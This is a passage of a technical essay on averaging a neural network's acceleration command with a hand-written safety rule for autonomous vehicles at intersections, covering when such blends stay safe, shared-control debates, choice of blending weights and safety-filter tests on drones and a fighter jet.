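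Networks trained by reinforcement learning do behave like this in some simulators. In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) studied driving policies in PufferDrive, a simulator built on recorded traffic scenes, where a policy chooses an acceleration and a steering rate ten times a second. Without limits on jerk, the policies learned to avoid collisions at the last moment by braking and steering sharply, well outside the range of even aggressive human driving. The researchers conclude that the resulting safety scores measure how permissive the simulator is more than how good the policy is.

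The reinforcement-learning networks at the intersection had the opposite fault. According to the journal version, they caused about as much discomfort as the imitation networks but crashed at an unacceptable rate. The two findings are compatible if smoothness and collision avoidance can compete, so that a network can be smooth by reacting too little or safe by reacting violently. They don't always compete, because in the plotted results the imitation networks trained in busier traffic and the network that the central computer assembled were smoother than the rule and had no collisions.

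The second premise therefore needs a qualification. A network doesn't necessarily drive smoothly, but one that imitates the rule can be smoother than the rule because training on averages of many examples softens the rule's abrupt changes.

### Was anything faster?

The evidence on speed comes mainly from the 2020 design, in which Jiang and colleagues supplemented the rule with two networks trained with speed as the reward. Adding the first network at each intersection raised average speed over the rule alone by 0.14% at 300 vehicles per lane per hour. The gain grew steadily with traffic, reaching 2.12% at 2,100 vehicles per lane per hour. At about 12 m/s, this largest gain saves a quarter of a second per 150 m.

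The formula that combines this first network with the rule lets the network make a car go faster than the rule would, but never slower, rather than averaging the two. A gain in speed is therefore almost built in. Jiang and colleagues didn't compare the design with a slightly less cautious rule, which might have achieved the same gain without a network.

The second network, at the central computer, does enter a weighted average, with a weight of 0.2. It is meant to spread the cars more evenly, because cars that are close together trigger the rule's braking. It added 0.23% to 1.04% to traffic speed, with the largest gain at 1,200 vehicles per lane per hour. Together the two networks made traffic 0.37% to 2.96% faster than the rule alone.

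Jiang and colleagues report a much larger headline result in the abstract of the published version, where the design improves travel efficiency by up to 4.59 times without collisions. That comparison is with Coder, which controls traffic lights using reinforcement learning. At the highest flow, the full design was 459% faster than Coder and 2.96% faster than the rule alone, so the rule alone must have been about 443% faster than Coder. Nearly all of the improvement comes from removing the traffic lights and letting cars coordinate their arrival, and would remain if both networks were switched off.

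Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that little room for improvement remains once speeds approach the theoretical maximum. This is a fair defence of the small gains, but it also means that their simulator was poorly suited to finding a network faster than the rule.

### What the average adds to a rule that doesn't crash

If the rule alone has no collisions and loses at most 3% in speed, the reason for running a network as well is unclear. Averaging cannot improve a collision ratio of zero, and the 2021 network can add little to the rule because it learned everything from it.

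Comfort is the best reason to average the network with the rule, because averaging halves the rule's jumps whenever the network's command stays steady. Wu and colleagues emphasise this benefit when they explain why they train a network, but they didn't test whether a simpler change to the rule would achieve the same thing.

One such change is to limit how much the rule's command may change at each step. Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s and the rule's command jumps from zero to −3 m/s² while the network continues to command zero. The weighted output goes to −1.5 m/s² in one step, which adds 225 to the sum of squared jerk. If the car instead follows the rule alone and reaches −3 m/s² in ten equal steps, it adds only 90. After one second, both cars have lost roughly 1.5 m/s. After two seconds, the car with the averaged command has lost 3 m/s and the car with the smoothed rule about 4.5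 m/s. The smoothed rule is gentler by this measure, but it brakes less than the average for the first half second, which could matter in a very late emergency. After that it brakes harder.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that limits of this kind can work well for a learned policy. At each step, their method computes which accelerations and steering rates keep the car within set limits on acceleration and jerk, and lets the policy choose only among those. Violations stayed below 1%. A designer could apply similar limits to a hand-written rule. The argument that adding a network improves comfort is plausible, but no one has yet compared the weighted output with a smoothed rule in the same traffic.

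### How far the results carry

The fall from at least 36% to zero is too large and consistent to be luck. Smaller differences deserve less confidence, because neither version of the 2021 paper reports repeated runs, error bars or the number of vehicles behind each ratio. Discomfort varies by a factor of 2.1 among the four networks in the table, with no clear relation to the share of records discarded, so some of this variation may be chance. The 55.71% reduction is a factor of 2.3, only slightly larger than the variation among those networks.

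Each design was also tested with only one network weight. The values 0.5 and 0.2 belong to different networks with different purposes, so comparing them does not show how ε affects the results. With the networks in the table, a weight of 0.3 might have made the ride even rougher, and a weight of 0.8 might have brought back some collisions. Trying several weights would be an obvious use of the public code, which is in shogun2015's repository *TAFI-MC* but has no instructions.

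No car in the simulator may drive below 6 m/s, so none can stop and wait. This makes collisions harder to avoid than on a real road, but it also prevents the delays that caution usually causes. On a real side road, an overcautious car may wait a long time for a gap, and two cars may each stop to let the other go. The finding that averaging does not reduce speed may therefore not hold in traffic that can stop.

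Other simplifications make the task easier. The vehicles are 2 m long, less than half the length of an ordinary car, so they need smaller gaps. Each car receives its neighbours' exact positions without delay. At 13 m/s, a delay of one time step would put a neighbour 1.3 m from its reported position. The rule and the network would receive the same wrong position, and averaging their commands would not correct the error.

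The most serious omission is probably human drivers, followed by turning traffic. Fan (2025), in *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a network of 14 intersections where robot vehicles shared the road with simulated human drivers. Fan ran each evaluation 100 times and measured the share of vehicles involved in at least one collision. With 12 of the intersections unsignalised and 7,897 vehicles, this share was 1.58% when 20% of the vehicles were robots and about 0.6% when 80% were. At a robot share of 60%, reducing the traffic by a quarter lowered the collision share from 0.88% to 0.12%, while replacing all left turns with straight paths instead lowered it to 0.19%. With ten unsignalised intersections, however, removing the left turns increased collisions at every robot share.

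The collision rate did not reach zero in any of Fan's settings. The study does not test averaging, because its robots chose only between stopping and going, and no rule's command was averaged with theirs. But it varied two of the conditions that Wu and colleagues held fixed, the presence of human drivers and the paths that cars take, and the collision rate changed several-fold.

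## When the average of two commands is safe

The average of two safe commands is safe when one car follows another in a lane, but it can be unsafe on crossing roads. The case for averaging depends on the car keeping the rule's safety when it gives the rule half the weight, and this is not always true. Wu and colleagues measured a collision ratio of 0%, which supports the assumption for four networks in one simulator.

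A command is safe if the car can still avoid a collision after carrying it out, so its safety depends on how long it lasts. An acceleration held all the way to the conflict point has to avoid the collision by itself. If the acceleration lasts only a tenth of a second, as in the simulator, it is safe as long as some later sequence of accelerations avoids the collision, so many more commands are safe.

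The average of two safe commands is always safe if the set of safe commands is convex, meaning that everything between any two of its members also belongs to it. For a single number such as an acceleration, this means that the safe commands form one unbroken interval. An average always lies between the two numbers that go into it, so it stays inside that interval whatever weight the network's command gets. If the safe range has a gap, the average can fall into it.

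### Following in one lane

Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s, 4 m behind a car that holds its speed at 8 m/s. To lose the speed difference of 4 m/s within 4 m, the rear car must brake at 4²/(2 · 4) = 2 m/s² or more. If it holds its command constant, the safe commands run from −3 to −2 m/s². A rule command of −3 m/s² and a network command of −2.2 m/s² are both in this range, so any weighted average of them is also safe. At ε = 0.5, the average is −2.6 m/s².

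A third car close behind would also set an upper limit on safe braking, because very hard braking would cause a rear-end crash. The safe commands would still form one interval, though a shorter one. Even two unsafe commands could then have a safe average, if one specified too much braking and the other too little.

If the safe commands form one interval at every step, and the rule's and the network's commands both lie in it, their average is also safe, so the car never leaves the states from which it can avoid a collision. But this guarantee requires the network's commands to always be safe, in which case the network would not need the rule to avoid collisions.

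### Two ways through a crossing

Suppose the car is 30 m from the conflict point and travelling at 10 m/s, and a vehicle on the other road will occupy that point between 2.8 and 3.4 s from now. If we treat the car as a point with constant acceleration a, its arrival time t satisfies 10t + ½at² = 30.

| Acceleration held (m/s²) | Arrival (s) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2.65 | passes first |
| 0 | 3.00 | collides |
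| −1 | 3.68 | passes second |

If the network commands +1 m/s² and the rule commands −1 m/s², either command would take the car through safely, but their average at a network weight of ε = 0.5 is 0 m/s², which causes a crash. The safe commands range from −3 to about −0.69 m/s² and from about 0.51 to 3 m/s². Any ε between roughly 0.15 and 0.75 puts the average in the unsafe gap between these ranges. Giving the rule more influence is therefore not always safer, since lowering ε from 0.9 to 0.5 turns a safe crossing into a collision.

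Once it is settled which car goes first, only one of the two intervals remains, and the problem within it is as simple as following a car in a lane. *Fine-grained acceleration control for autonomous intersection management using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) therefore goes too far in citing non-convex constraints of this kind as the reason conventional control methods do not apply at intersections. Wu and colleagues' virtual lane roughly settles the order, because the car nearer to the conflict point appears ahead and the rule treats the other as its follower. If the rule and the network both command braking from the lower interval, any average of the two is safe. Two safe commands can have an unsafe average here only if they imply different orders.

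A network that imitates the rule will usually imply the same order as the rule, and is most likely to differ where the rule switches between braking and accelerating. On the sensible reading of the rule's sign, the car brakes if its nearer neighbour on the virtual lane is ahead and accelerates if that neighbour is behind. With one neighbour 5 m ahead and another 5.1 m behind, the rule brakes at about 1.6 m/s², provided no collision is due within a second and the vehicle ahead holds its speed. If the two distances are swapped, it accelerates at the same rate. Training on squared error pulls the network towards the middle of such conflicting examples, so the network could command something near zero even before its output is averaged with the rule's.

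When each command lasts only a tenth of a second, there may be no gap between the safe commands at first. Suppose the car coasts at 10 m/s. For the first 1.5 s, every command is safe for one more step, because the car can still speed up and pass first or slow down and pass second. At 1.6 s, a gap opens between about 1 and 2 m/s². Accelerating at 1.5 m/s² for that step would leave the car too slow to pass first and too fast to pass second. At 1.7 s, the car can no longer pass first and has to brake at 2 m/s² or harder. An early average of zero therefore does no immediate harm, but a run of them is dangerous because it uses up the time in which the car could still pass either first or second.

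### When only the rule's command is safe

Suppose at 1.7 s the rule commands −3 m/s² and the network still commands +1 m/s². The average is −3 + 4ε, which reaches the necessary −2 m/s² only if ε is at most 0.25. With ε = 0.5, the car brakes at only 1 m/s² for that step. Even full braking afterward is then about two hundredths of a second too late.

The same calculation works for any situation in which the car must not accelerate by more than some limit. Let s be the highest safe acceleration, and suppose that the rule's command is at or below s and the network's is above it. The average is safe if

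ε ≤ (s − a_rule) / (a_network − a_rule)

The numerator is the rule's surplus braking, meaning how much harder it brakes than necessary. The denominator is the distance between the two commands. In the example, the surplus is 1 m/s² and the distance is 4 m/s², which gives 0.25.

A rule that brakes exactly as hard as necessary has no surplus, so the bound is zero and giving any weight to an unsafe network command makes the average unsafe. Averaging therefore needs a rule that brakes harder than necessary, and a designer who removed this surplus, perhaps for comfort, would make the average less safe. At ε = 0.5, the network's shortfall in braking must not exceed the rule's surplus.

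The bound also gives a guarantee against the worst possible network. If the network commands full acceleration, +3 m/s², while the rule commands full braking, the average is −3 + 6ε. A weight of 0.1 leaves 2.4 m/s² of braking and a weight of 0.25 leaves 1.5 m/s², but at 0.5, the weight that Wu and colleagues chose, the car does not brake at all. Because s changes from moment to moment, a fixed weight is either low enough for the worst moment or risky at some moments. This is the main argument for weights that change with danger.

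### The dispute over blending human and computer commands

Robotics researchers have argued about the same average for years in shared control, where a person and a computer jointly control a robot, a wheelchair or a car. The usual formula is

u = ε · u_operator + (1 − ε) · u_autonomy

Here ε is the operator's share, because the operator, like the network, may command something unsafe. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, derives this formula from a more general model and shows how much it assumes. The model assigns probabilities to the future paths of the operator, the robot and the people around them, and the robot follows the most probable combination. One factor in the model rewards agreement with the operator:

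exp(−(u − u_operator)² / 2γ)

The smaller γ is, the more closely the robot has to follow the operator. To get the weighted average, Trautman adds two assumptions: the operator wants exactly what the current input commands, and the autonomy's good commands cluster around a single best one in a bell curve with variance V. The most probable command is then the peak of the product of two bell curves, which is a weighted average with

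ε = V / (V + γ)

The operator gets more influence when V is large, meaning many commands are nearly as good as the autonomy's best. A fixed weight of 0.5 amounts to assuming that V and γ are always equal.

At the crossing, the good commands cluster around two values, so the second assumption fails. Suppose the autonomy assigns a probability of 0.6 to a cluster around −1 m/s² and 0.4 to a cluster around +1, with V and γ both 0.25, and the operator commands +1. Blending takes the autonomy's single best command, −1, and averages it with +1 to get zero, which causes the crash. Trautman's model keeps both clusters and multiplies each one's probability by

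exp(−(distance to the operator's command)² / 2(V + γ))

This factor is 0.018 for the cluster around −1 and 1 for the cluster around +1. The cluster around +1 is then about 36 times as probable as the one around −1, so the car accelerates and passes first.

Trautman proves that blending is in general suboptimal when the operator's or the autonomy's distribution has several peaks. "Suboptimal" here means that the average is not the most probable command in Trautman's model, and the theorem does not imply that the average is unsafe. Trautman grants that blending is optimal if the operator's and the autonomy's best choices lie close together. The paper reports no experiments, and its evidence that two safe inputs can produce a collision is a drawing of paths through an obstacle field. However, one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that averaging two safe commands is always safe, and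 the arithmetic of the crossing gives another.

Trautman (2017), in *Breaking the Human-Robot Deadlock*, describes the problem as a choice between freezing and colliding, for instance when the robot steers left around an obstacle and the person steers right. In the intersection simulator, the equivalent disagreement is over who goes first, and the minimum speed of 6 m/s rules out freezing. Trautman proposes combining whole distributions instead of one command from each side. Wu and colleagues' rule can't be combined this way as it stands, because it computes only one acceleration.

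*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) gives the further example of a driver who looks up near an intersection, wrongly believes that the car is about to crash, and jerks the wheel. Averaging the driver's command with the computer's safe one produces an unsafe movement. Trautman concedes that a collision guard, which ignores unsafe inputs, would prevent the crash, but objects that the guarded car could then never merge into heavy traffic. The computer would find no route safe enough and would override a driver who had spotted a gap. But this objection applies to an overcautious guard, and one that judged gaps better would let the driver through. Such thought experiments are not enough to support Trautman's conclusion that blending cannot be used for assistive driving.

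Defenders of blending reply that the two commands need not be so far apart. *Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) describes a system in which the robot first predicts which object the person is reaching for, then computes its own command towards that object. If the prediction is right, both commands lead to the same goal. Dragan and Srinivasa also argue that the blending weight should depend on how good the prediction is. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), they draw on a user study to add that the weight should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user.

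This is a good reply to the charge that blending has to use a fixed weight, but it only partly answers the problem of the gap. Two commands can lead to the same goal on different sides of an obstacle, and Dragan and Srinivasa themselves noticed that some users steered the robot's arm above obstacles while others went around. Trautman also objects on statistical grounds that a robot counts the same information twice if it uses the operator's input to choose its own command and then averages the two. Similarly, the network at the intersection learned from the rule, so agreement between them is not independent evidence that the command is safe.

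Another defence of blending is that people dislike losing control. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) favours smooth blending over methods that interrupt or override the operator, which it considers intrusive. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, likewise note that switching control to the computer may reduce the person's satisfaction. This may well be the best reason for blending human commands, but it does not apply to a neural network, which cannot be dissatisfied. Smoothness is therefore the only remaining argument for blending in a self-driving car.

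Experiments give the critics some support. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, had ten people use a simulated robot arm to move three cubes into a basket through clutter. When the computer blended its own movements with theirs, collisions tended to increase, unless a safety filter corrected the blended command afterwards. Collisions were fewest with the filter and no blending. Guler and colleagues claim no statistical significance for these differences. Ten people is a small sample, but Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, found that it was the median for studies in the field with more than two participants.

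A more constructive response is to keep the blend but design one side of it so that the result is safe. *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu, 2016) blends the probabilities of actions instead of the actions themselves. If the person would choose "up" and the computer "right", there is no action halfway between, but the robot can choose each with some probability. In a small example, the riskiest strategy reaches a bad state with probability 0.36 and the safest with probability 0.16, while the specification permits at most 0.21. An equal blend reaches a bad state with probability 0.25, which exceeds the limit. These numbers imply that the riskiest strategy's share can be at most about 0.29, which is again a bound on ε.

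Choosing at random would not by itself make the crossing safe. If the car chose between +1 and −1 m/s² at random every tenth of a second, the choices would largely cancel, and it would collide about 99 times in 100. Choosing once and holding the command would always work. Jansen and colleagues' method limits the risk by computing the collision probability of the complete blended strategy and adjusting the computer's part until that probability is low enough. The guarantee assumes that the model of the surroundings is right and that the person behaves as in the recorded data. According to Cubuktepe and colleagues, no earlier blending method had a formal guarantee beyond statistical confidence bounds.

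Blending is still used despite the criticism. Hagenow and colleagues counted it in 32 of 195 shared-control papers from 2020 to 2024, and the number per year was roughly stable. Only optimisation appeared in more papers, with 41.

### Why the average often works anyway

One reason for this persistence may be that a blended command can be corrected many times. The car at the intersection computes a new average ten times a second, and the rule commands harder braking as another vehicle gets closer on the virtual lane. If the rule uses natural logarithms, the vehicle ahead holds its speed, and no collision is due within a second, the rule commands −1 m/s² at 6.1 m, −2 m/s² at 4.5 m and −3 m/s² at 3.3 m.

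Suppose the car needs to brake at 1 m/s². The rule alone commands this at 6.1 m. If the network has half the weight and commands zero, the rule has to command −2 m/s², which it does at 4.5 m. If the network commands +1 m/s², the rule has to command −3 m/s², which it does at 3.3 m. The car brakes at 1 m/s² in all three cases, but in the last two it does so later and with less room, and by then it may need to brake harder. The rule's command drops abruptly at a time to collision of one second, which speeds up the correction.

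The delay can keep the car from yielding in time at a crossing. In the example with the conflict point occupied from 2.8 to 3.4 s, suppose the network keeps commanding +1 m/s² and the rule starts at −1 m/s², so the car coasts. If the rule then changes to full braking, the average becomes −1 m/s², and the car passes second only if the change comes within the first 0.57 s. Without the network, the change could have come as late as 1.7 s.

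The correction stops working when the rule reaches its limit. If the limit of −3 m/s² applies before averaging and the network commands more than +1 m/s², the car can never brake at 1 m/s², however often it recomputes the average. If the limit applies only after averaging, the average can still reach −1.8 m/s² when the network commands full acceleration.

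## How the weight is chosen

Wu and colleagues set the network weight ε to a constant 0.5. Other researchers have compared several constants while training the network, or varied ε with the network's apparent reliability or the vehicle's distance from danger.

### A constant weight during training

Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, average the commands of a network and a hand-written controller while reinforcement learning is still adjusting the network. Their formula gives the network a share of 1/(1 + λ) and the controller a share of λ/(1 + λ), so

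ε = 1 / (1 + λ)

A λ of 1 gives an ε of 0.5, and a λ of 5 gives about 0.17.

The number λ is the strength of a penalty for departing from the rule. The weighted average is the command a that minimises

(a − a_network)² + λ · (a − a_rule)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives a = (a_network + λ · a_rule) / (1 + λ), which is the average again. Suppose the network commands +1 m/s², the rule commands −3 m/s² and λ is 1. The objective is 4 + 4 = 8 at the average of −1 m/s², compared with 16 at the network's own command. Statisticians call this kind of penalty regularization, hence the paper's title.

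Cheng and colleagues also describe the average as the command closest to the network's within a limited distance of the rule's. This is true only if the distance limit varies with the situation. With a fixed limit of 1 m/s² and a rule command of −3 m/s², a network command of −2.5 would pass unchanged, and a network command of +3 would become −2. The average at ε = 0.5 gives −2.75 and 0. A constant weight of 0.5 therefore halves every disagreement, including small ones that need no correction, and still leaves half of each large one.

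Cheng and colleagues average mainly because reinforcement learning is erratic. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting points can produce very different policies. The rule's command is the same in every run, so averaging with it reduces the spread. If the network's command in some situation has variance V across runs and the network's weight is ε, the averaged command has variance ε²V. That is a quarter of V at ε = 0.5 and about 3% of V at ε = 0.17. They prove this for the variance that a single training update introduces. The reduction is in the variance of the commands, and a policy with steadier commands doesn't necessarily earn more reward.

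The drawback of averaging is bias, because a poor rule pulls the car away from the best policy. Suppose the best command is +1 m/s², the network has learned it, and the rule commands −1 m/s². At ε = 0.5 the averaged command is 0, so its error is 1 m/s², half the rule's error. Whenever the network has learned the best command, the error is 1 − ε times the rule's.

The bias theorem contains the same factor, but its proof wrongly treats the average of the two commands as a mixture of probabilities, which amounts to choosing one command at random. The proof measures the distance between two policies by the difference in their action probabilities. In the example, a random choice would pick +1 half the time, so its distance from the best policy would be 0.5, which matches the theorem. The average never picks +1, so its distance is 1. Averaging still involves a trade-off between variance and bias,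 but the printed bound applies to random mixing.

### Stable is not the same as safe

A further theorem concerns stability. It requires a rule designed by H-infinity control, a method for making controllers tolerate the worst disturbances, and it treats the network's departures from the rule as one more disturbance. Suppose these departures never exceed C, and the errors of the vehicle model never exceed D. The system then settles within a distance R of a chosen set point and stays there, where

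R = k₁ · D + k₂ · ε · C

The constants k₁ and k₂ are smaller for a more robust rule. Lowering ε shrinks R, though never below k₁ · D.

Stability prevents collisions only when the region around the set point contains no collisions. For a car that follows another, the set point could be a gap of 20 m at equal speeds. If R allows the gap to vary by 5 m, the cars cannot touch. If R allows it to vary by 25 m, the theorem still holds, but a crash is possible.

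A crossing has no natural set point, because the car has to pass through the conflict point and safety depends on when it does. In the earlier example, the car must not arrive there between 2.8 and 3.4 s. Staying near a planned path would help only if R were small enough to keep the car from arriving in that interval.

The theorem also doesn't cover Cheng and colleagues' own driving experiments, because they used an H-infinity controller only to balance a pole on a cart. Their car-following and racing rules were simpler.

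### What worked in training

The car-following experiment used recordings of cars driving in a line along eight miles of single-lane public road. Cheng and colleagues cut the recordings into ten-second episodes with chains of five cars, and used the average of the policy and the rule to set the fourth car's acceleration. The reward penalised fuel consumption and gaps of less than 10 m, with an extra penalty below 2 m. The rule was crude and commanded an acceleration of either +2.5 or −5, presumably in m/s², to keep the car between its neighbours.

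Cheng and colleagues trained the network six times for each of several weights, with different random seeds. Reward was highest when λ was about 5, which makes ε about 0.17. Performance fell sharply when ε was much larger, which they attribute to having too little data to search so many possible policies. When ε was smaller, the network had little room to improve on the rule. For the cart and pole, the best λ was about 4, which makes ε about 0.2.

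In the racing simulator TORCS, the network received 29 sensor readings and controlled acceleration, steering and braking. Cheng and colleagues trained it five times at each weight and compared lap times. Intermediate weights again did well. The rule mattered a great deal here, since a network without it never completed a lap when trained with either of two other algorithms.

These results support a much smaller ε than the 0.5 of Wu and colleagues. At ε = 1/6, a car whose rule commands −3 m/s² would still brake at 2 m/s² if the network commanded +3 m/s². But Cheng and colleagues chose their weights by reward and report no collision counts. The best ε depends on how much data the network has learned from, so a larger one might work better after longer training. The recorded neighbours presumably could not react to the fourth car, which would make following easier in some episodes and harder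 in others.

### Training with the average or adding it afterwards

Wu and colleagues averaged only after training, while Cheng and colleagues also averaged during training, so their network learned in the situations that averaging leads to.

They also tried two alternatives to averaging on the cart and pole. In one, they trained the network to copy the controller and then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the other, they put the penalty for departing from the controller into the training objective. Both gave lower rewards and more variable results than averaging during training. A network that starts as a copy of the rule can evidently lose the benefit once it begins to learn by trial and error. Wu and colleagues' network never learns by trial and error, so the result is not a direct criticism of their design.

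When commands are averaged during training, the reward can be linked to either the network's own command or the executed average. *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning* (Cramer, Sabirov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method of Cheng and colleagues uses the executed average. The network then learns which command is best to execute, which is not always the command it should output. Suppose again that the best command is +1 m/s² and the rule commands −1. At ε = 0.5 the network should output +3, because the average is then +1. A network that has learned from executed commands outputs +1, so the average is 0 and the car coasts.

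The alternative is to record the network's own command and treat the averaging as part of the environment, as *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* does for its sum. The network can then learn to exaggerate its commands to cancel the rule's bias, but only within its command limits. At ε = 1/6, even a network command of +3 m/s² yields only −0.33 m/s², so a small ε keeps the car close to the rule whatever the network learns.

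How much the network should exaggerate depends on ε. In the example, the right output is +3 at ε = 0.5, +1.5 at ε = 0.8 and +1 at ε = 1. Cramer and colleagues therefore give the network the current weight as an extra input. They demonstrate the problem with a controller that constantly pushes a cart to the left while the network tries to balance a pole on it. Of the three formulations they compared, only theirs worked with both a fixed weight and a changing one.

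Such a network poses a risk that an imitation network does not, because its exaggerated commands are suitable only when averaged with the rule's. If an engineer later raised ε without also changing the input, the car could accelerate at 3 m/s² when 1 m/s² was right.

### A weight that follows the network's confidence

Cheng and colleagues also tested a weight that changes at every step. It relies on a value function, which many reinforcement-learning methods train alongside the policy. The value Q(s, a) is a prediction of the total future reward after command a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. One step later, the program can check this prediction against the reward r it has just received and the new prediction:

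δ = r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here s′ and a′ are the next situation and command, and γ is the discount factor. The difference δ is the temporal-difference error. Cheng and colleagues set λ = λ_max · (1 − e^(−C|δ|)), which in terms of the network weight is

ε = 1 / (1 + λ_max · (1 − e^(−C|δ|)))

The constants λ_max and C need tuning. The program can compute the error δ only after a step, so it uses the δ from the previous step. If λ_max is 5 and C is 1, ε is 1 when δ is zero, 0.68 when δ is 0.1 and 0.24 when δ is 1. It never falls below about 0.17. The network therefore has complete control when the error is zero and keeps some control however large the error becomes.

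In the racing simulator, this scheme produced the best policy and varied clearly less between runs than reinforcement learning without the rule. It also did well on the cart-pole and car-following tasks, where it roughly matched a well-tuned constant weight. There is good evidence that it speeds up learning.

This weighting is much weaker as a safety device, because δ measures surprise rather than danger. If a network's training included no cars from the side road, its value function predicts no crash when one appears. As the two cars approach each other, no penalty arrives, each prediction agrees with the next, and δ stays at zero. The network's weight, ε, therefore stays at 1 until the collision and drops one step later.

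Even with a correct value function, a bad network can have full control, because the value function predicts the reward of the policy that is driving, good or bad. If the network always brakes too late and the value function accurately predicts the crash, δ is again zero and the network has full control.

Errors in the two predictions that make up δ can also cancel. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a value function that is too high by 100 in every situation. With γ = 0.99, the two predictions are too high by 99 and 100, so δ shows an error of only 1. A value function that is wrong by just 1, in random directions, produces an error of the same average size. Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that if relevant experience is missing from the data, the error can be exactly zero on all the data while the values are arbitrarily wrong.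 In their experiments, the training method with the smallest errors in δ did not have the most accurate values, even with a million recorded steps from the policy under study. They did not study blended control, but a weight based on δ has the same problem.

Cramer and colleagues instead measure confidence by how closely several trained value functions agree, and they lower ε when the functions disagree. In an unfamiliar situation, the value functions have no common data to keep their estimates close, so the estimates are likely to diverge before anything bad has happened. Disagreement is therefore a better warning than δ on the unfamiliar side road, though it does not reveal a mistake that all the value functions share. On a simulated racing task, their method learned faster than earlier adaptive methods, failed less often during training and transferred better to new tracks.

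Wu and colleagues' imitation network has no value function, so neither measure is available for it. The closest equivalent would be to compare the commands of the four networks they trained at different intersections. Those commands must have differed in heavy traffic, because only one of the four crashed there.

### A weight that follows the safety margin

A more direct approach is to reduce ε as the vehicle nears the point where a crash becomes unavoidable. *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (Singletary, Swann and colleagues, 2022) does this with a backup controller that stops the drone and makes it hover. Many times a second, a program simulates what would happen if the backup controller took over immediately. The safety margin h is the smallest value of a distance-like measure along that simulated path, provided the path ends in a safe state such as a hover. A positive margin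 means the backup controller would still work, and zero means it would only just work.

The weight then follows from

ε = 1 − e^(−βh)

for positive h, and is zero otherwise. In the drone's case ε is the share of a human pilot, who has the role that the network has in a self-driving car. The constant β determines how late the backup controller steps in.

In this example, a car must not cross a line on the road, and the backup is full braking at 3 m/s². At speed v the car needs v²/6 metres to stop, so at a distance x from the line its margin is x − v²/6. At 12 m/s and 40 m from the line, the margin is 40 − 24 = 16 m. The table uses a β of 0.2 per metre and a network that commands +1 m/s² throughout.

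| Safety margin (m) | Network weight ε | Executed acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.98 | +0.93 |
| 10 | 0.86 | +0.46 |
| 5 | 0.63 | −0.47 |
| 2 | 0.33 | −1.68 |
| 1 | 0.18 | −2.27 |
| 0 | 0 | −3.00 |

The vehicle stays in the set of safe states whatever the network commands. To leave the set, it would first have to reach the edge, where the margin is zero. At the edge ε is also zero, so the backup controller alone determines the command, and that controller by definition keeps the vehicle in the set.

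The same thing is visible in the car's equations. The margin changes at the rate

dh/dt = −ε · v · (a_network + 3) / 3

If the network brakes fully, the margin stays constant. If it commands anything else, the margin shrinks, but more and more slowly as ε falls, and never reaches zero. With a constant ε, the margin would shrink to zero.

Among other things, the guarantee requires a backup controller that provably keeps the vehicle safe starting from the states in question and whose command changes continuously with the situation. Wu and colleagues' rule does not qualify, because nobody has proved that it prevents every collision, and its command jumps at a time to collision of one second. The guarantee also requires a safety value that reaches zero at the last moment when the controller can prevent a crash, and the rule's safety value does not meet this requirement.

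The vehicle model must also be accurate. If the program uses a braking rate of 3 m/s² but the road allows only 2.5 m/s², a car travelling at 12 m/s needs 28.8 m to stop instead of 24 m, and a computed margin of 4 m is actually −0.8 m.

Finally, the proof assumes that the command changes continuously, but a computer updates it in steps. With a β of 1 per metre, a car at 12 m/s with a margin of 0.5 m gets an ε of 0.39. If the network commands +1 m/s², a single 0.1 s step reduces the margin to about −0.13 m. The smaller β in the table avoids this, but it makes the car brake earlier.

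### Tests on drones and a fighter jet

The racing drone's 10 g microcontroller ran this calculation 400 times a second, taking about a third of a millisecond each time. For high speeds, Singletary and colleagues replaced h in the formula with h/v, where v is the speed towards the boundary, so a fast drone gets a lower ε than a slow one at the same margin.

In one outdoor test, the pilot flew the drone at up to 104 km/h towards an invisible barrier 40 m away and kept trying to cross it. The drone began to brake 15 m from the barrier and came no closer than 1.7 m. This implies an average deceleration of about 31 m/s², ten times the limit in the intersection simulator. In another test, the pilot sent no commands at a height of 70 m, as if the radio had failed. The drone fell, reached 60 km/h and stopped 1.8 m above the ground. In every flight that Singletary and colleagues plot, the drone stayed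 inside its permitted space and ε stayed above zero.

The fall also shows how cautious the method can be. In a simulation of the same test without air resistance, the drone's top speed was 70 km/h, which a falling object reaches after 19 m. The filter must therefore have begun slowing the drone about 50 m above the ground, far earlier than necessary for a drone that can brake so hard.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the same formula on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet. In September 2024, the aircraft completed 14 test points in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base. A human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, and the program predicted it with a model that treats the aircraft as a point.

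In the altitude test, the aircraft stayed between the limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot pushed against each in turn. In a test with a boundary on the map, the pilot flew straight at the boundary. The aircraft banked until it was flying parallel to it, and the pilot tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds while ε was close to zero. The longest test combined limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the pilot repeatedly tried to exceed them for ten minutes.

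The aircraft exceeded its g-force limit several times, by fractions of a g. This was not a failure of the blend, because the system enforced that limit by cutting off the command at 4 g. The measured force overshot because the aircraft's actuators responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed.

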